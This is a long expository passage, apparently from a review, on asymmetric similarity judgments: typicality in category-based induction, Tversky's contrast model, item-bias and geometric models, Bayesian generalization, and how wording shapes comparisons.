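But choices can be asymmetric even when all the answers are equally available and similarity is symmetric, because each answer competes with the others. Suppose that leopard and tiger have a similarity of 4 in both directions, and that people choose each answer in proportion to its similarity to the prompt. If the only other candidate for "leopard" is "cheetah", also with a similarity of 4, people will answer "tiger" half the time. If the other candidates for "tiger" are "lion", with a similarity of 8, and "cat", with 4, they will answer "leopard" only a quarter of the time. Likewise, the nearest town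 to a remote farm may be ten miles away, while the town has hundreds of closer neighbours, even though the distance between the farm and the town is the same in both directions.

If a good dot pattern resembles many others, it may be the best match for several of them, although it can have only one best match itself. Asymmetries in the patterns people produce therefore do not refute a symmetric measure of similarity unless the experiment accounts for the competing answers. The same caution applies to tests of embeddings on word associations, since a symmetric score can predict asymmetric answers when combined with a rule for choosing among competing answers.

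### Extending a property to another category member

Inferences about categories are a fourth kind of evidence. *Inductive judgments about natural categories* (Rips, 1975) reports three experiments with 404 undergraduates in total. Participants imagined an island with several species of bird or mammal. They learned that one species had a new contagious disease, and estimated what proportion of each of the other species would also have it.

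Participants gave higher estimates when the first species was a typical member of its category. *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, by Rein, Goldwater and Markman, gives an example from Rips's results. When sparrows had the disease, participants estimated that 32% of geese would have it, compared with 17% when eagles had it. Sparrows and eagles are about equally similar to geese, but sparrows are more typical birds.

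This comparison changes the first species but does not reverse a pair. Hampton and Cannon (2004), in *Category-based induction*, explain how Rips got from this comparison to a conclusion about reversed pairs. He asked another group to rate similarities, used multidimensional scaling to turn their ratings into a map, and predicted the disease estimates from distances on the map. Both the first species' distance from the category as a whole (its typicality) and its distance from the second species helped predict the estimates. The typicality of the second species made no significant difference. So an inference from a typical to an atypical species should be stronger than the reverse.

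Rips's map was symmetric, so his explanation does not need an asymmetric similarity between the two species. The asymmetry comes entirely from the typicality of the starting species, which works as an item bias. According to *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, typicality has this effect because people who know little about a new property assume it is distributed like familiar ones. Sparrows share many of their known properties with other birds, so a new property of sparrows is more likely to be common among birds. This inference is reasonable even for someone who thinks sparrows are as similar to geese as geese are to sparrows.

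Later tests of reversed pairs had mixed results. In 1990, Osherson and colleagues replaced the disease with properties about which people have no useful knowledge, such as using serotonin as a neurotransmitter, to stop participants from reasoning about diet or habitat. When participants chose between inferring from mice to bats and from bats to mice, they divided evenly, although mice are more typical mammals. Ratings of the conclusion's probability did not differ significantly either. Osherson and colleagues found a reliable asymmetry only when they mixed the question with others and told participants that one argument in each pair was always stronger, however slightly. Hampton and Cannon call the evidence for the asymmetry "fairly weak" and say the earlier failures could be due to a small number of test items.

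Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) ran a more systematic test in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*. Their 110 participants saw two arguments at a time and indicated on a 6-point scale which was stronger. To test for asymmetry, the researchers made 24 pairs of arguments each for mammals, birds and vehicles, choosing the items so that the two in each pair differed clearly in typicality. The asymmetry was clear for birds (p < 0.001), borderline for vehicles (p = 0.05) and not significant for mammals (p = 0.4).

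About nine people judged each pair, so the experiment could have missed a modest asymmetry for mammals. But the same participants showed a clear effect of typicality in all three domains when the inference was from one member to the whole category. In an earlier experiment that compared an inference from robins to all birds with one from penguins to all birds, more than 90% of people chose the robin argument. The effect of typicality on inferences about a whole category is therefore well established, but the asymmetry between two members is much less so. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Han and colleagues tested on the same arguments as their participants, showed no significant asymmetry in any domain.

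One reason for the difference may be that people also prefer typical conclusions. Hampton and Cannon built 22 sets of three animals, each with a starting species and two possible conclusions that were equally similar to it, but one more typical than the other. They asked 48 students to choose between the conclusions, for example by deciding whether a fact about vultures gave a better reason to believe the same of robins or of ostriches. The students chose the more typical conclusion 58% of the time, and 34 of the 48 showed this preference overall. A separate check found no sign that familiarity explained the preference.

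These two preferences favor opposite orders of the same argument. An argument from mice to bats has a typical starting species but an atypical conclusion, and an argument from bats to mice has the reverse. If both preferences are about equally strong, they cancel out and participants divide evenly, as they did in 1990. An asymmetry remains only if the starting species matters more than the conclusion.

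Hampton and Cannon's result also counts against Steven Sloman's rival explanation. In his model, an inference is weaker when the species in the conclusion has many features, because the starting species covers a smaller share of them. If typical species have more features, this explains why an inference to a typical species is weaker. But the model also predicts that people will prefer the atypical conclusion when the starting species stays the same, and Hampton and Cannon found the opposite.

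Asymmetric similarity remains a possible explanation for stronger inferences from typical to atypical members than the reverse. Tversky's theory would predict this if people judge how similar the species in the conclusion is to the starting one, making the conclusion the subject and the starting species the referent. Hampton and Cannon consider this explanation but point out that Aguilar and Medin failed to find asymmetries in similarity ratings. Hampton and Cannon suggest that the asymmetry in inferences may come from the category instead. An atypical species might hardly bring the whole category to mind, whereas the category, once in mind, extends to most of its members.

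The word "typical" can be misleading because, for some categories, people's idea of a good example is an ideal member rather than an average one. Rein and colleagues described both kinds of member to 46 students, who rated how good an example each was and estimated how much of the category would share a new property of that member. An ideal predator, for instance, was smart, strong, agile, cunning and camouflaged. For categories defined by a role, such as predators, pets and jobs, the students rated ideal members as slightly better examples than average ones (6.9 against 6.6 on an 11-point scale), but drew stronger inferences from the average members (6.1 against 5.2).

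This supports Rips's explanation, since an average member is a better guide to the rest of its category than an ideal one. It also suggests that inferences are strengthened by something other than prominence in Tversky's sense, because a cunning, camouflaged predator was a weaker basis for inference than an average one, though it may well be more salient.

### Where behaviour and ratings disagree

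The errors in the letter experiment, unlike ratings, cannot come from habits of wording, since such habits would not make anyone mistake an F for an E. A demand effect is also unlikely, because participants were trying to answer correctly and saw each letter only for an instant.

The asymmetry in these errors is also large enough to matter for modeling. A symmetric model that predicted the midpoint, 14.75%, would be off by about 2.4 percentage points in each direction, or roughly a sixth of that rate. By contrast, the largest replication using ratings of countries found almost no asymmetry.

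This disagreement has two plausible explanations. People may perceive similarity asymmetrically but even out the difference when they have time to think about a rating. Or similarity may be symmetric, and the asymmetry may come from other parts of the tasks, such as allowing for noise or choosing between competing answers. Corter's experiments favour the second explanation for identification errors, because crowding changed how people identified items but not how they rated them. Rips's model favours it for inferences, because it predicts the asymmetry from a symmetric map.

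The letter experiment is harder to dismiss, but it used brief, noisy displays and pairs in which one letter's shape contained the other's. It shows that people can mistake one item for another more often than the reverse, even without a bias towards naming either one. It does not show whether similarity between countries or animals is asymmetric in the same sense. Testing that would require measuring both ratings and behaviour with the same pairs.

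## Mathematical models of asymmetric similarity

In Tversky's letter experiment, people mistook an F for an E more often than they mistook an E for an F. E may have some property of its own that makes other letters seem more similar to it than it seems to them. Or the asymmetry may be specific to this pair, in which case it is not evidence of how E compares with other letters. A symmetric embedding can reproduce asymmetries that come from single items with one extra number per item, but it can't reproduce asymmetries that come from pairs this way. Most mathematical models of asymmetric similarity, including Tversky's own in its simplest form, attribute asymmetries to single items.

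### The contrast model

Tversky described each item as a set of features instead of a point in a space. A feature can be a part such as a mouth, a property such as colour or a more abstract quality such as complexity. If A and B are the feature sets of items a and b, then A∩B contains the features they share, A−B contains those that only a has, and B−A contains those that only b has. The contrast model defines the similarity of a to b as

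S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A−B) − βf(B−A).

The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and the weights θ, α and β are zero or greater. Shared features increase similarity, and features that belong to only one item reduce it. The value f(A) is the overall salience of a, which is what Tversky meant by its prominence. He thought salience depends on intensity, frequency, familiarity, good form and how much information the item carries.

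The asymmetry comes from a further assumption, the focusing hypothesis. When people judge how similar a is to b, they concentrate on the subject, a, so its distinctive features count for more than those of the referent. In the formula, this means α > β. Reversing the comparison swaps A and B:

S(b,a) = θf(A∩B) − αf(B−A) − βf(A−B).

Subtracting this from the first formula cancels the shared features and leaves

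S(a,b) − S(b,a) = (α − β)[f(B−A) − f(A−B)].

Suppose that North Korea (a) and China (b) share features with a total salience of 4. North Korea's distinctive features add up to 2, and China's, because most people know more about China, add up to 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the two similarities are:

- North Korea to China: 4 − 0.7×2 − 0.3×6 = 0.8
- China to North Korea: 4 − 0.7×6 − 0.3×2 = −0.8

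The difference is 1.6, which matches the difference formula (0.4 × 4). The negative value doesn't matter because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

The asymmetry disappears if the two items have equally salient distinctive features, or if α equals β. Tversky expected α and β to be equal when the question is not directional. With both weights at 0.5, the example gives a similarity of 0 in either order.

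This flexibility makes the contrast model hard to refute with ratings. If reversing the order of the items makes no difference, as in the largest replication with countries, a defender can say that α and β happened to be equal. The focusing hypothesis, not the model alone, predicts that human similarity is asymmetric, so the failed replications are evidence against that hypothesis rather than against describing items by their features.

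Tversky proved that the contrast model follows from assumptions about which pairs people find more similar than others. One assumption is that similarity rises when items gain shared features or lose distinctive ones. If the features of block letters are their lines, E should be more similar to F than to I, because E and F share more lines. Another assumption is independence, which Tversky illustrated with simple drawings of faces. Suppose a pair of faces with one combination of shared profile and distinctive mouth is more similar than a pair with another combination. Changing the eyebrow that distinguishes the faces, in the same way in both pairs, should not reverse that ranking.

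Together with two more technical assumptions, these guarantee that some f and some weights order all the pairs correctly. Tversky compared the result to expected utility theory, which derives numerical utilities from a person's preferences between gambles. He added that describing objects by features is probably more problematic than describing gambles by probabilities. Any test of the assumptions also tests the researcher's list of features, so if the test fails, either the assumptions or the list could be wrong.

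Tversky asked 40 participants to list the features of 12 vehicles, such as an airplane and a sled, and 48 others to rate the similarity of all 66 pairs. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features two vehicles shared and at −0.36 with the number that only one of them had, so feature counts predict similarity fairly well. But Tversky treated the task as symmetric, so it doesn't test whether the features of the subject of a comparison count for more. Researchers can also infer features from the similarity judgments themselves. DeSarbo and colleagues developed a scaling method that does this by fitting the contrast model to asymmetric data, with hidden dimensions in place of listed features.

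Tversky also proposed a ratio model, which uses the same ingredients but keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

S(a,b) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A−B) + βf(B−A)].

With the numbers above, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 / (4 + 1.4 + 1.8), or about 0.56. In the other direction, it is 4 / (4 + 4.2 + 0.6), or about 0.45. Several older measures are special cases of this model. If α and β are both 1, similarity is the salience of the shared features divided by the salience of all features that belong to either item. If α is 1 and β is 0, similarity is the proportion of the subject's features that the referent shares. Setting β to 0 makes the model as asymmetric as it can be for a given α.

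### Similarity plus item biases

Tversky presented the contrast model as an alternative to geometry, but a geometric model can produce the same asymmetries with a small addition. The psychologist Eric Holman proposed a general form for such models in 1979, and Robert Nosofsky used it in a 1991 review to argue that many asymmetries reflect properties of individual items. Johannesson gives the model as

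p(i,j) = F[s(i,j) + r(i) + c(j)].

Here p(i,j) is the observed similarity of i to j, such as a rating or an error rate. The term s(i,j) is a symmetric similarity, which could come from distances in a space. The item bias r(i) applies whenever i is the subject, and the item bias c(j) applies whenever j is the referent. F can be any increasing function, because people may not use a rating scale evenly.

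The contrast model has this form if f is additive, meaning that the salience of a set of features is the sum of the saliences of its parts. The features that only a has are then worth f(A) − f(A∩B), and those that only b has are worth f(B) − f(A∩B). Substituting both into the contrast model gives

S(a,b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B).

The first term is the same in both orders, so it can serve as s. The second depends only on the subject and the third only on the referent, so they are item biases. In the example, North Korea has a total salience of 4 + 2 = 6 and China has 4 + 6 = 10. The similarity of North Korea to China is therefore 2×4 − 0.7×6 − 0.3×10 = 0.8, as before, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 2×4 − 0.7×10 − 0.3×6 = −0.8.

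The term s cancels when we subtract the similarity in one order from the similarity in the other, so it doesn't affect the asymmetry. We could replace the shared features with the distance between two points, keep the biases, and get the same difference of 1.6. Asymmetric judgments therefore rule out a purely symmetric space, but they are compatible with a symmetric space that has one bias per item. This means they don't show that people compare lists of features rather than positions in a space.

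One bias per item is enough because only the difference between an item's two biases matters. If we define h(i) = c(i) − r(i), then when F leaves its input unchanged,

p(i,j) − p(j,i) = h(j) − h(i).

When an item has a high h, other items are more similar to it than it is to them. In the contrast model, h is the item's salience multiplied by (α − β), which gives 4 for China and 2.4 for North Korea.

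Item bias can also describe competition between possible answers in an identification or word-association task. The similarity choice model, a standard model of identification, multiplies the similarity between the item shown and each possible answer by a bias towards that answer, then divides by the total for all the answers. This total depends on the item shown, so dividing by it acts as an item bias. In the earlier example, the total was 8 for "leopard" and 16 for "tiger", which accounts for the whole asymmetry. An item bias in a fitted model may therefore reflect prominence, a habit of responding or competition from other answers, and the fit alone does not distinguish between them.

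### A test with three items

Item biases can produce an asymmetry of any size between two items, so a single pair can't show whether they are the right explanation. Three items can. If F leaves its input unchanged, the directional differences around a loop must cancel:

[p(a,b) − p(b,a)] + [p(b,c) − p(c,b)] + [p(c,a) − p(a,c)] = 0.

Replacing each bracket with a difference in h turns the sum into h(b) − h(a) + h(c) − h(b) + h(a) − h(c), which is zero because each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

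Suppose that North Korea is rated 1.6 points more similar to China than China is to North Korea, and that China is rated 1 point less similar to Vietnam than Vietnam is to China. If item biases alone produce these asymmetries, Vietnam must be rated 0.6 points less similar to North Korea than North Korea is to Vietnam. If it were instead rated 0.5 points more similar, the three differences would sum to 1.1 (1.6 − 1 + 0.5) instead of 0, and no choice of biases could fit all three pairs. The asymmetry would have to depend partly on the particular pair being compared.

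The exact sum depends on F. If similarities and biases multiply, as in the similarity choice model, the differences cancel only after we take logarithms. A weaker version of the test works for any increasing F. If a is more similar to b than b is to a, and b is more similar to c than c is to b, then a must be more similar to c than c is to a. A cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, would rule out item bias whatever scale people used.

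A larger set of items provides many such tests. For example, 36 Morse code signals form 630 pairs, each with its own directional difference, but the item biases have only 35 free values to explain them, because adding the same amount to every h leaves the differences unchanged. A good fit to all the pairs would therefore be informative.

For ratings of countries, however, this test would probably be too noisy to be useful. The sum combines six averages, and if each has a standard error of 0.4 points and the errors are independent, the sum has a standard error of about 1 point. The average asymmetry that Tversky found was less than half of that. A researcher could easily get a sum near zero because the asymmetries were too small to measure, and mistake it for support for item bias.

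The contrast model itself can fail the test if f is not additive. *New axioms for the contrast model of similarity* (Osherson, 1987) gives a separate set of axioms for the additive version, which shows that additivity is a real assumption. It would be false if, for example, each new feature added less salience than the one before. Suppose salience is the square root of the number of features, b has all the features of a plus 9 more, and c has all the features of b plus 16 more. The salience of the distinctive features is then √9 = 3 between a and b, √16 = 4 between b and c, and √25 = 5 between a and c. The sum around the loop is (α − β)(3 + 4 − 5), which is zero only if α equals β and is 0.8 with the weights used earlier.

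Researchers can also study asymmetry in a whole table of similarities at once. *Making Sense of Direction* (Borkum, 1997) explains that any such table splits into a symmetric part, made by averaging the two orders of each pair, and a remainder that contains only the asymmetry. For North Korea and China, the symmetric part is 0 and the remainder is 0.8 in one direction and −0.8 in the other. In 1977, John Gower developed a method that breaks the remainder into simpler patterns. In the simplest pattern, called item bias, the items lie along a line and the asymmetry between two items is the distance from one to the other.

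Borkum collected directional ratings for every pair of members of two categories, with members chosen to differ in typicality, and found no asymmetry. The study had a 90% chance of detecting even a weak relationship between typicality and asymmetry. Typicality correlated strongly with the main pattern in the symmetric part of the ratings. This is expected if typical members affect similarity equally as subject and as referent, which corresponds to α = β in the additive contrast model.

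### How well item biases fit

Johannesson's relative prominence model is a simple version of item bias. It multiplies a symmetric similarity by the prominence of the referent divided by that of the subject:

p(i,j) = s(i,j) × prominence(j) / prominence(i).

If China is 1.25 times as prominent as North Korea and their symmetric similarity is 10, North Korea's similarity to China is 12.5 and China's to North Korea is 8. Johannesson estimated prominence from the similarities rather than measuring it separately.

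To test the model, Johannesson had six people, five of them colleagues, rate the similarity of all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries on a 20-point scale. Eight people did the same for nine colours. Johannesson also reanalysed five sets of confusion data from Nosofsky's review, and compared the model with a symmetric one that always predicted the midpoint of the values for a pair's two orders. The table gives the average relative errors for four of the seven data sets.

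| Data | Symmetric midpoint | Relative prominence |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, six participants | 0.154 | 0.043 |
| Colours, eight participants | 0.216 | 0.033 |
| Morse code confusions | 0.174 | 0.053 |
| Loudness judgments with biased payoffs | 12.245 | 0.170 |

The comparison is unfair to the symmetric model. Johannesson's error measure divides each miss by the observed value, which makes the midpoint of the two ratings a poor prediction. If someone rates a pair 1 in one order and 5 in the other, the midpoint of 3 misses by 200% and 40%. A prediction of 1.2 in both orders is just as symmetric but misses by only 20% and 76%. Johannesson adjusted the item-bias models to make relative error small but did not do the same for the symmetric model, so some of the large gap in the table has nothing to do with asymmetry.

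The model also had slightly lower errors than a rival that multiplies similarity by separate biases for the subject and the referent (0.043 versus 0.049 for the countries). This difference isn't evidence for the model, because the two models are equivalent for comparisons between different items. Whatever the rival's biases are, we can absorb part of them into the symmetric similarity and write the rest as a ratio of prominences. The difference must come from the fitting procedure, which Johannesson acknowledged did not find the best possible values.

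A better test is to predict ratings that were not used to fit the model. Johannesson fitted the models to part of each person's ratings and compared the predictions with the full set. For countries, the item-bias models matched the best symmetric result only when no more than about 15 of the 72 ratings were missing. The item-bias models' advantage was clearer for colours. There were few participants, and most were academics who knew Johannesson, so neither result is strong evidence about people in general.

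The estimated prominences for colours also did not match what Rosch's work on prototypes would suggest. The nine colours ran from magenta through pure red to orange. Pure red did not have the highest prominence, although it should have if it were the natural reference point. A model can therefore describe asymmetries by giving each item a prominence, even when those prominences don't match what researchers mean by the word.

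Johannesson notes that Nosofsky's review includes asymmetries that item biases cannot describe. All the models fit one data set from the review poorly, the loudness judgments in the last row of the table. The relative prominence model's error was 0.170 on this data set, compared with 0.061 or less on the other six. In that experiment, Diana Kornbrot used payoffs to encourage participants to underestimate loudness. The poor fit is plausibly because the payoffs made "level 3" attractive after a louder sound and unattractive after a quieter one, so the bias depended on both the sound and the answer rather than favouring one answer throughout.

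### Crowding and exposure

Item-bias models say little about where the biases come from. Krumhansl's proposal about crowding, published in 1978 as the distance-density model, gives a geometric answer: people may make finer distinctions in crowded regions of a similarity space. Corter writes the model as

d′(x,y) = d(x,y) + aD(x) + bD(y),

where d is an ordinary distance, D measures how many other items are nearby, and a and b are positive weights. If people focus on the subject, x, then a is greater than b. Suppose that two items are at a distance of 4, that their densities are 5 and 2, and that the weights are 0.3 and 0.1. The dissimilarity is 4 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 5.7 with the crowded item as the subject and 4 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 5.1 with it as the referent.

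This model is also an item-bias model, with density in place of salience. It passes the three-item test, as the additive contrast model does, so the test can't be used to choose between them. Unlike the additive contrast model, it predicts that an item's bias depends on the other items in the set. Adding near-copies of an item should make that item seem less similar to everything else, even though neither the item nor the things being compared with it have changed.

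Krumhansl supported the model with existing data. Among pairs of Morse signals at about the same distance on a map, people confused those in the crowded centre less often than those near the edge. But the map came from the same confusions it was supposed to explain, so the argument is partly circular. Appelman and Mayzner avoided this problem in 1982 by calculating the density of letters from their features. They found that density predicted asymmetries in identification errors better than the number of features did. But if people focus on the letter they are shown, the model predicts that they will mistake a letter in a crowded region for other letters less often than they mistake other letters for it, and the data showed the opposite.

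Corter's experiments, in which crowding affected identification but not ratings, are stronger evidence. With the ellipses, the difference between the two groups was small and well within chance (t(49) = 0.82), and it ran opposite to the direction Krumhansl's model predicts. These experiments didn't measure asymmetry in ratings, but if crowding doesn't change how similar two items seem, it can't make them seem more similar in one direction than in the other.

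Exposure is a more promising cause of item bias. In *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002), participants' ratings of colours became more asymmetric after they had seen some colours ten times as often as others. The experimenters chose which colours to show more often, so the result is evidence of causation, unlike a correlation between prominence and asymmetry for familiar countries. It also suggests that asymmetry doesn't require many distinctive features, since a patch of colour has few. Tversky's theory can accommodate the finding because it counts frequency and familiarity as sources of salience, but a geometric model can do so just as easily by giving frequently seen colours a larger bias.

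### Projections between subspaces

In 2013, Emmanuel Pothos, Jerome Busemeyer and Jennifer Trueblood proposed a different kind of geometric model, which represents each concept as a subspace, such as a line or a plane, instead of a point. The more people know about a concept, the more dimensions its subspace has. The model uses mathematics from quantum theory, where the order of two measurements can affect the result, but it doesn't assume that the brain relies on quantum physics.

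A vector of length 1 represents the person's state of mind before the comparison. To calculate the similarity of North Korea to China, the model projects this vector onto the subspace for North Korea, which means finding the nearest point in that subspace. It then projects the result onto the subspace for China. The similarity is the squared length of the final vector. To calculate the similarity of China to North Korea, the model makes the same projections in the opposite order.

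Pothos and colleagues assumed that the starting state is neutral, so that its projections onto the two concepts have the same length. The asymmetry then comes from the second projection. Suppose that North Korea is a line and China is a plane. Projecting a vector from the line onto the plane finds the closest match in the plane, whereas a vector already in the plane may point well away from the line and so have a shorter projection onto it. The similarity of the line to the plane is therefore always at least as great as the reverse. Two lines always have the same similarity in both orders.

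In a made-up three-dimensional example, the starting vector is (0.71, 0.71, 0). The line along the first axis represents North Korea, and the plane perpendicular to (0.6, 0.4, 0.69) represents China.

- **North Korea to China:** the projection onto the line is (0.71, 0, 0), with a squared length of 0.5. Projecting this onto the plane keeps 64% of the squared length, so the similarity is 0.32.
- **China to North Korea:** the projection onto the plane is (0.28, 0.42, −0.49), which also has a squared length of 0.5. Projecting this onto the line keeps only the first number, so the similarity is 0.28², or 0.08.

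This model can produce asymmetries that item biases cannot. Suppose we add Russia as another plane, at right angles to the vector (0.2, 0.8, 0.57). The starting state is neutral for all three countries, and the similarities are as follows.

| Pair | In this order | In the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea to China | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| North Korea to Russia | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| China to Russia | 0.49 | 0.49 |

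China is as similar to Russia as Russia is to China, so an item-bias model must give them the same bias and predict the same asymmetry between North Korea and each of them. But the difference is 0.24 for China and 0.16 for Russia, and the ratios, 4 and 1.5, are even further apart. The three-item sum is 0.08 rather than 0. Careful measurements of three items could therefore distinguish the item-bias model from the additive contrast model, even though both predict that North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

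The asymmetry depends heavily on the neutral starting state. If the starting vector instead pointed in a random direction, with all directions equally likely, a plane would on average capture more of it than a line would in the first step. Comparisons that began with China would then start with an advantage that exactly cancelled China's disadvantage in the second step, so the two similarities would be equal when averaged over all starting vectors. Larger subspaces therefore don't produce the asymmetry by themselves. Neutrality is a reasonable assumption, since nothing has yet favoured either country, but this model relies on it as much as Tversky's relies on the focusing hypothesis.

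Pothos and colleagues designed the model to explain Tversky's findings, including the country ratings that later researchers could not reproduce, so agreement with those ratings is weak support for it. If the real asymmetry in ratings is close to zero, the model has to account for why the order of two concepts barely affects their rating even when people know one much better than the other.

### Similarity as generalization

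In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths treated similarity as a by-product of reasoning about unknown properties. Suppose someone learns that item x has some property. The person considers many hypotheses about which items have it, each a set containing x. The chance that item y also has the property is the total probability of the hypotheses that contain y.

The probabilities follow Bayes' rule, which combines how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand with how probable it makes the evidence. If x is a random example of the items with the property, the chance of drawing it is 1 in 10 for a set of 10 items and 1 in 100 for a set of 100. The model therefore gives narrow hypotheses more weight, which is why people might generalize readily between two items that share a rare feature.

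Each hypothesis acts as a feature, since an item either belongs to the set or doesn't. If f adds up the weights of the hypotheses, the chance that y shares x's property is f(X∩Y)/f(X), the proportion of x's features that y also has. This is a version of Tversky's ratio model. Gentner (2002) explains in *Exhuming similarity* that Tenenbaum and Griffiths obtained it by treating x as the referent and y as the subject, then setting α to 0 and β to 1, so that only the referent's distinctive features reduce similarity.

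Gentner objects that this model reverses Tversky's focusing hypothesis, in which α is greater than β, and so predicts the wrong asymmetry. In the earlier example, North Korea and China share features worth 4, out of a total of 6 for North Korea and 10 for China. Similarity is 4/10, or 0.4, when China is the referent and 4/6, or about 0.67, when North Korea is. In the model, then, China is more similar to North Korea than North Korea is to China. Gentner's own example is Nepal, which people are supposed to find more similar to China than China is to Nepal.

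The objection is correct about the formula, but it depends on which item is treated as known. If the subject is x instead, the similarity of North Korea to China becomes 4/6 and the reverse becomes 4/10, as Tversky predicted. Bayes' rule does not require either choice. Gentner's reading is more natural, though, because people usually compare something unfamiliar with something they know to learn about the unfamiliar thing. Someone who hears that Nepal is like China will probably use facts about China to guess what Nepal is like.

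Tenenbaum and Griffiths's model divides the shared features, which are the same in both orders, by the total for one of the two items. This gives an item bias whether people treat the subject or the referent as the source of information. The model therefore passes the three-item test on a logarithmic scale, and a symmetric measure of overlap with one number per item can reproduce its asymmetries exactly. The direction of the asymmetry depends on which item people treat as the source, and experiments can test this by changing the wording of a comparison.

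## Experiments on wording and the role of the reference point

The contrast model and its geometric alternatives all build asymmetry into the similarity score. Other researchers think it arises later, when someone puts a comparison into words or interprets one. On this view, North Korea and China may have a single degree of similarity, but a sentence comparing them gives the two nouns different roles, and China suits one of those roles better.

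### "Similar" as a symmetric word

A relation is symmetric if it always holds in both directions. For example, if Pat is married to Chris, then Chris is married to Pat. Tversky's findings seemed to show that similarity isn't symmetric. Lila Gleitman, Henry Gleitman and colleagues (1996) argued in *Similar, and similar concepts* that it is, and that the apparent asymmetry comes from the grammar of the sentences.

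A linguistic test supports treating "similar" as a symmetric word. When a symmetric word has no object, it needs a plural subject and takes on a reciprocal meaning. "John and Bill are similar" means that they are similar to each other, whereas "John is similar" sounds unfinished. "Drown" is not symmetric, so "the swimmer drowned" is a complete sentence, and "the swimmer and the lifeguard drowned" doesn't mean that they drowned each other.

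People's intuitions about symmetry mostly agree with this test. *Symmetry and Symmetrical Predicates* (Gleitman and Partee, 2020) reproduces a table from the 1996 work in which participants rated the symmetry of 40 words from 1 to 5. "Similar" scored 3.94, the same as "near" and "different", while "equal" scored 4.89 and "hit" scored 1.89. All of the 20 highest-scoring words pass the grammatical test except "resemble", which scored 4.11 even though "John and Bill resemble" isn't a grammatical sentence.

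Gleitman and colleagues then reproduced the apparent asymmetry of "similar" with 20 symmetric words, including "equal" and "identical". This is a serious problem for Tversky's interpretation, because if different reactions to the two word orders show that similarity is asymmetric, they also show that equality is asymmetric, even though a can't equal b unless b equals a.

Gleitman and colleagues base their explanation on the linguist Leonard Talmy's distinction between figure and ground. The figure is the object being located, and the ground is the landmark used to locate it. In "the bicycle is next to the garage", the subject, the bicycle, is the figure and the garage is the ground. The reverse order sounds odd because garages make better landmarks than bicycles. When asked when someone would say that a garage is next to a bicycle, one person imagined a little garage on wheels going round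 a big statue of a bicycle. Another imagined somebody building a garage beside a parked bicycle. Both invented a situation in which the bicycle was the landmark. The distance between the two objects is the same whichever is mentioned first, so people can strongly prefer one order even when the relation is symmetric.

Two sentences can also describe the same fact but imply different things. If a scooter collides with a bus, the bus also collides with the scooter. Gleitman and Partee propose that "collide" itself means only that two things hit each other while at least one was moving. A speaker who makes the scooter the subject implies that it was the one that moved or caused the crash. Likewise, "similar" could have a symmetric meaning, while the order of the nouns conveys which country is the reference point.

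### Sentences with invented words

People already know that some countries are more prominent than others, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a sentence's wording when it compares real countries. Gleitman and colleagues avoided this problem by using invented nouns. Participants read sentences such as "The zup is similar to the rif" and judged which of the two was more important, more famous, older, bigger or less mobile. "Rif" counted as +1 and "zup" as −1, so an average of zero would mean no preference.

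| Property | Average preference for the referent |
|---|---|
| Important | 0.45 |
| Old | 0.41 |
| Famous | 0.38 |
| Big | 0.38 |
| Immobile | 0.15 |

All five averages were significantly above zero. Participants knew nothing about zups or rifs, so their impressions must have come from the sentence. Sentences meant as praise can also create such impressions. Gleitman and Partee cite a 2018 study by Eleanor Chestnut and Ellen Markman, which found that "girls are as good as boys at math" implies that boys are probably better.

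The experiment shows that people treat the referent as the more prominent item, but not why. If Tversky was right that speakers put the prominent item second because similarity is greater in that direction, listeners could have learned this pattern from ordinary conversation and applied it to zups and rifs. The questions were also about qualities such as importance and fame, not similarity, so the results are good evidence that word order conveys prominence but don't show whether it changes judged similarity.

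According to Gleitman and colleagues, the difference disappears when both nouns share a grammatical position, as in "North Korea and China are similar". In *Real-time processing of symmetrical predicates*, Vurgun, Yun and colleagues (2024) later tracked participants' eyes as they listened to sentences and sorted each one into a folder marked with a symmetric or an asymmetric icon. The grammar began to influence their choices before the sentence ended, which suggests that people pick up on it quickly.

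### How a comparison produces inferences

Bowdle and Gentner (1997), in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*, offer a reason for putting the landmark second. Speakers tend to start with what is under discussion and then add new information, which listeners expect. In "Saddam Hussein is similar to Adolf Hitler", the referent, Hitler, supplies new claims about Hussein, such as the claim that Hussein has genocidal tendencies. People should therefore prefer the order that tells them more about the subject.

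How much a comparison can tell them depends on structural alignment, the process of matching the relations in one description with those in another. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a computer model that Gentner helped to develop, does this in four steps:

1. It matches every property or relation that appears in both descriptions, even if some of the matches conflict.
2. It groups the matches into consistent clusters. Each element can have only one partner, and if two relations match, the things they relate must match too.
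3. It combines the clusters into two or three larger interpretations and chooses the one with the most connected structure. A chain of causes beats a list of isolated facts.
4. It takes facts about the referent that are connected to the shared structure but missing from the subject, and proposes them as inferences about the subject.

Bowdle and Gentner ran the model on two stories about monks. Peter spills his food, is dismayed because he considers wasting food a sin, and fasts for a week until he feels he has repented. Luke also spills his food, fasts and repents, but his story doesn't include a reason. It instead includes his elders' expectation that he will become a prominent figure.

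The model produced the same alignment in both directions. When it compared Luke to Peter, it inferred that Luke was also dismayed because he thought wasting food was a sin, and that this was why he repented. When it compared Peter to Luke, it made no inferences, because the elders' expectations had no connection to the fasting. The first three steps are symmetric, and only the fourth depends on direction. Bowdle and Gentner conclude that similarity is "a symmetric relation, but an asymmetric process".

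The researchers wrote the model's versions of the stories by hand, including the background knowledge that people fast to repent. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism can produce a directional result, but experiments are needed to test whether people do something similar.

### Coherent and incoherent stories

Bowdle and Gentner wrote 18 coherent stories and made three weaker versions of each by removing the main cause, replacing it with one that didn't fit the plot, or shuffling the events. In the first experiment, 48 students read a coherent story alongside a weaker version and chose between "Story A is like Story B" and "Story B is like Story A". They made the coherent story the referent 76% of the time.

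Other groups of 48 saw the same pairs. One group used either story to make an inference about the other, and another rated on a 7-point scale how informative a comparison was. The table shows the results for each kind of weaker story. The coherence gap comes from a separate group's ratings, also on a 7-point scale.

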